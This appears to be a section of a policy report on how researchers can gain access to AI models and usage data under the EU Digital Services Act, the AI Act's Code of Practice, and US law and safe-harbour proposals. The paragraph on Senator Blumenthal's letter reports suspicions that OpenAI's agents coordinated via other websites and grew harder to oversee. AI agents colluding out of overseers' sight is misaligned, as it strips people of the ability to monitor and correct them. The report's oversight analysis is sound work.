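On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to fall under the DSA's strictest rules in its own right. It qualified because OpenAI had reported at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* puts the number of designated services at 28 after that day's additions. OpenAI has four months to comply, and the extra duties apply by January 2027, according to the Commission's announcement. Researchers therefore could not yet make OpenAI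 answer a vetted request in early December.

OpenAI's European company is in Dublin, so the Irish regulator will decide on requests. Some of the questions from earlier in this subject would fit the law much better than others:

| Question | Likely to qualify? |
|---|---|
| Are some ChatGPT users becoming emotionally dependent on it? | Yes, since the DSA counts serious harm to mental well-being as a systemic risk |
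| How often does ChatGPT give wrong answers about elections? | Yes, since effects on elections are also on the list |
| How much time do new models save programmers? | Probably not, since this is not a risk the law names |
| What do people use Claude for? | No, since the Commission has not designated Claude |

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so OpenAI might argue that the rules don't cover conversations in which nobody searches for anything. That could matter a great deal, because people discuss loneliness with chatbots in such conversations.

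It is also uncertain whether researchers could use Article 40 to get query access. The article provides access to data, but Stanford's results in the Anthropic pilot did not exist until Claude had read each conversation and chosen a label. According to Tech Policy Press, it is unclear whether the rules cover even information that a platform has already inferred about its users. OpenAI could therefore say it has no data on, for example, how many users are lonely. The coordinator could offer the conversations in a secure room instead, but that would intrude on privacy much more than a table of percentages. It would be odd if the law made the more intrusive option easier to obtain. The Commission could prevent this by stating that a company may have to run an analysis.

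Chatbots that are part of a service already under the DSA, such as Microsoft's Copilot, might be covered too. Harrington and Vermeulen report that two European non-profits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, asked Microsoft for data on Copilot use in 2024, before the detailed rules existed.

#### How the first requests have fared

Nobody appears to have published a study based on vetted access. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, written in late 2025, predicted the first decisions in February 2026, which matches the 80-day limit. Coordinators were still assessing applications and preparing guidance for researchers when they met with platforms later in 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable*. At the meeting, companies described their work on requests and data catalogues. This is slow, but a new procedure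 whose first stage takes nearly four months was unlikely to produce papers in its first year.

The older route, for public data, has a longer record, and it isn't encouraging. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access, as European Interest reports. The case against X, Elon Musk's social network, has gone furthest:

- In December 2023 the Commission opened proceedings.
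- In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, one of which was obstructing researchers. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, identifies this as the first non-compliance decision under the Act.
- In July 2026 it accepted X's plan for giving researchers access. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that X then had six months to carry it out.

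If X meets that deadline, researchers will have waited about three years from the start of the case for access to public posts. A dispute over private chatbot conversations would raise harder questions about privacy and trade secrets. In three years, an AI company may also have replaced the model the researcher wanted to study with one several versions newer.

*Research opportunities and challenges* warns that industry resistance could leave the law with little effect, and recommends dedicated funding for independent research. Anthropic paid for its partners' runs and lent them staff, but a legal right to access provides neither money nor staff. A university that wins its case still needs someone to pay for the work.

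### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The DSA covers services the public uses, while a separate EU law, the AI Act, covers the models behind them. The AI Act creates a role for outside evaluators but gives other researchers no right to data.

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, including by attacking them on purpose, and to reduce any serious risks. Developers may do the testing themselves. Harrington and Vermeulen complained that the law did not specify minimum conditions for outside scrutiny.

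The Code of Practice of July 2025 filled part of this gap. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model that poses serious risks. A company can skip the evaluation only if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed, or if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified.

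Signatories also promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after its release, and to publish the criteria for choosing them. They promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for their tests or publications, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as users' data and public safety. A company can normally delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 business days.

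These terms are better than most evaluators had before, but the company still chooses the evaluator, and "adequate" and "qualified" are vague enough that a company and its critics could interpret them very differently. How deep the access should go is also open to interpretation, so Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels. A company can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show by other means that it complies with the Act.

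#### What the Commission can demand

The Commission gained its powers to enforce these parts of the AI Act on 2 August 2026. It can now:

- demand documents and other information about a model (Article 91)
- evaluate a model itself when the documents are not enough or when it suspects serious risks, with access through an API or other technical means, including source code (Article 92)
- appoint independent experts to carry out that evaluation (Article 92)
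- require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93)
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101)

Article 92 is the closest equivalent in EU law to a bank supervisor's power to inspect a bank. The Commission can appoint an expert whom the company doesn't trust, and a company that refuses access may be fined. This partly answers the objection that Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it chose.

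However, the Commission, not researchers, decides which model to examine and what to ask. Its experts work under confidentiality rules, so the public may learn only the outcome. The Act gives businesses that build products on a model a specific right to complain to the Commission's AI Office about the developer, but it gives no equivalent right to researchers who have been refused access. Because the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, the Commission may have trouble examining a model that a company uses only internally. Apollo and others think some of the worst risks could come from such models.

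### Law and proposals in the United States

The US has no federal law that gives outside researchers access to an AI company's models or records. An October 2023 executive order used a defence law to make developers report the results of safety tests to the Department of Commerce, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The White House Accord of 2026 relies on companies' pledges.

Members of Congress can question AI companies, and some do so in detail. In September 2026, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published a list of questions to OpenAI. The office asked what OpenAI had done to assess whether technical changes to its Astra model would make its agents harder to oversee. It also asked when the company learned that its agents may have used other websites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this. Answering these questions requires internal records. A company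 does not have to reply to a senator's letter, but a congressional committee can compel a reply by subpoena if it has enough votes or a willing chair.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before release or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Congress does not appear to have passed it. Like the EU's AI Act, the bill would put a government agency in charge and leave universities and non-profits dependent on that agency for a role.

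States have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must also say how far outsiders took part in assessing its catastrophic risks. A company can comply by saying that nobody did, but this is still useful because it shows customers, journalists and legislators a gap they wouldn't see if the company said nothing. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

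The United States and Europe therefore differ less on model testing than on usage data. In both places, companies still mostly choose their own evaluators, although the European Commission can now appoint its own. Only the EU has a procedure through which an academic could obtain a company's private data on users even if the company would rather not deal with them.

### A safe harbour for independent testing

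Some research needs no permission to begin, since anyone with an account can ask a chatbot dangerous questions and publish the answers. But Longpre and colleagues found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited research into most of the sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Researchers also feared lawsuits.

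They argue that this distorts research even when a company never acts. Someone who depends on an account for all their work may study something milder than whether a model helps with weapons. Someone who finds a flaw may tell only a few friends. The evidence is again the experience of the authors and their colleagues, so it shows that the problem is real but not how common it is.

Their proposal has two parts:

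- **A legal safe harbour.** The company promises not to sue people who test its products in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws.
- **A technical safe harbour.** The company promises not to suspend their accounts for that testing.

An obvious objection is that criminals will call themselves researchers. The legal part deals with this fairly well because it protects good-faith conduct rather than a job title, and someone who uses a flaw to hurt people, or sells it, has not acted in good faith. The technical part is harder because a company has to react to a suspicious account before it knows who is behind it. Longpre and colleagues propose that universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance, and that companies offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Advance approval avoids interruptions but brings back a gatekeeper that people without an institution may struggle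 to get past. An appeal is open to everyone, but a researcher could lose weeks of work while waiting.

The proposal asks companies for a voluntary commitment, so "access by right" overstates it. US law gives researchers only partial protection. Under Department of Justice policy since 2022, prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, however, and a test for political bias may not count as security research. In 2024 researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption to protect people who bypass a model's safeguards to study it. The Office refused on the ground that researchers' main difficulty was the companies' control of their own platforms, not the copyright rule in question. The EU Code's ban on retaliation is the firmest protection so far, but it covers evaluators to whom a company has given access under the Code, not everyone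 with an account.

A safe harbour protects a researcher's account, but the researcher will still run into the model's refusals and the filters around it. Several safety researchers now consider these a serious obstacle. Longpre and colleagues also limit their proposal to systems already released to the public, so it would not help anyone test a model before launch.

Above all, it does not give access to internal data. An auditor could use it to test a chatbot for political pandering and publish the result without fear, but it would not help an academic find out how often real users receive such answers, or a journalist find out when the company's staff first noticed the problem.
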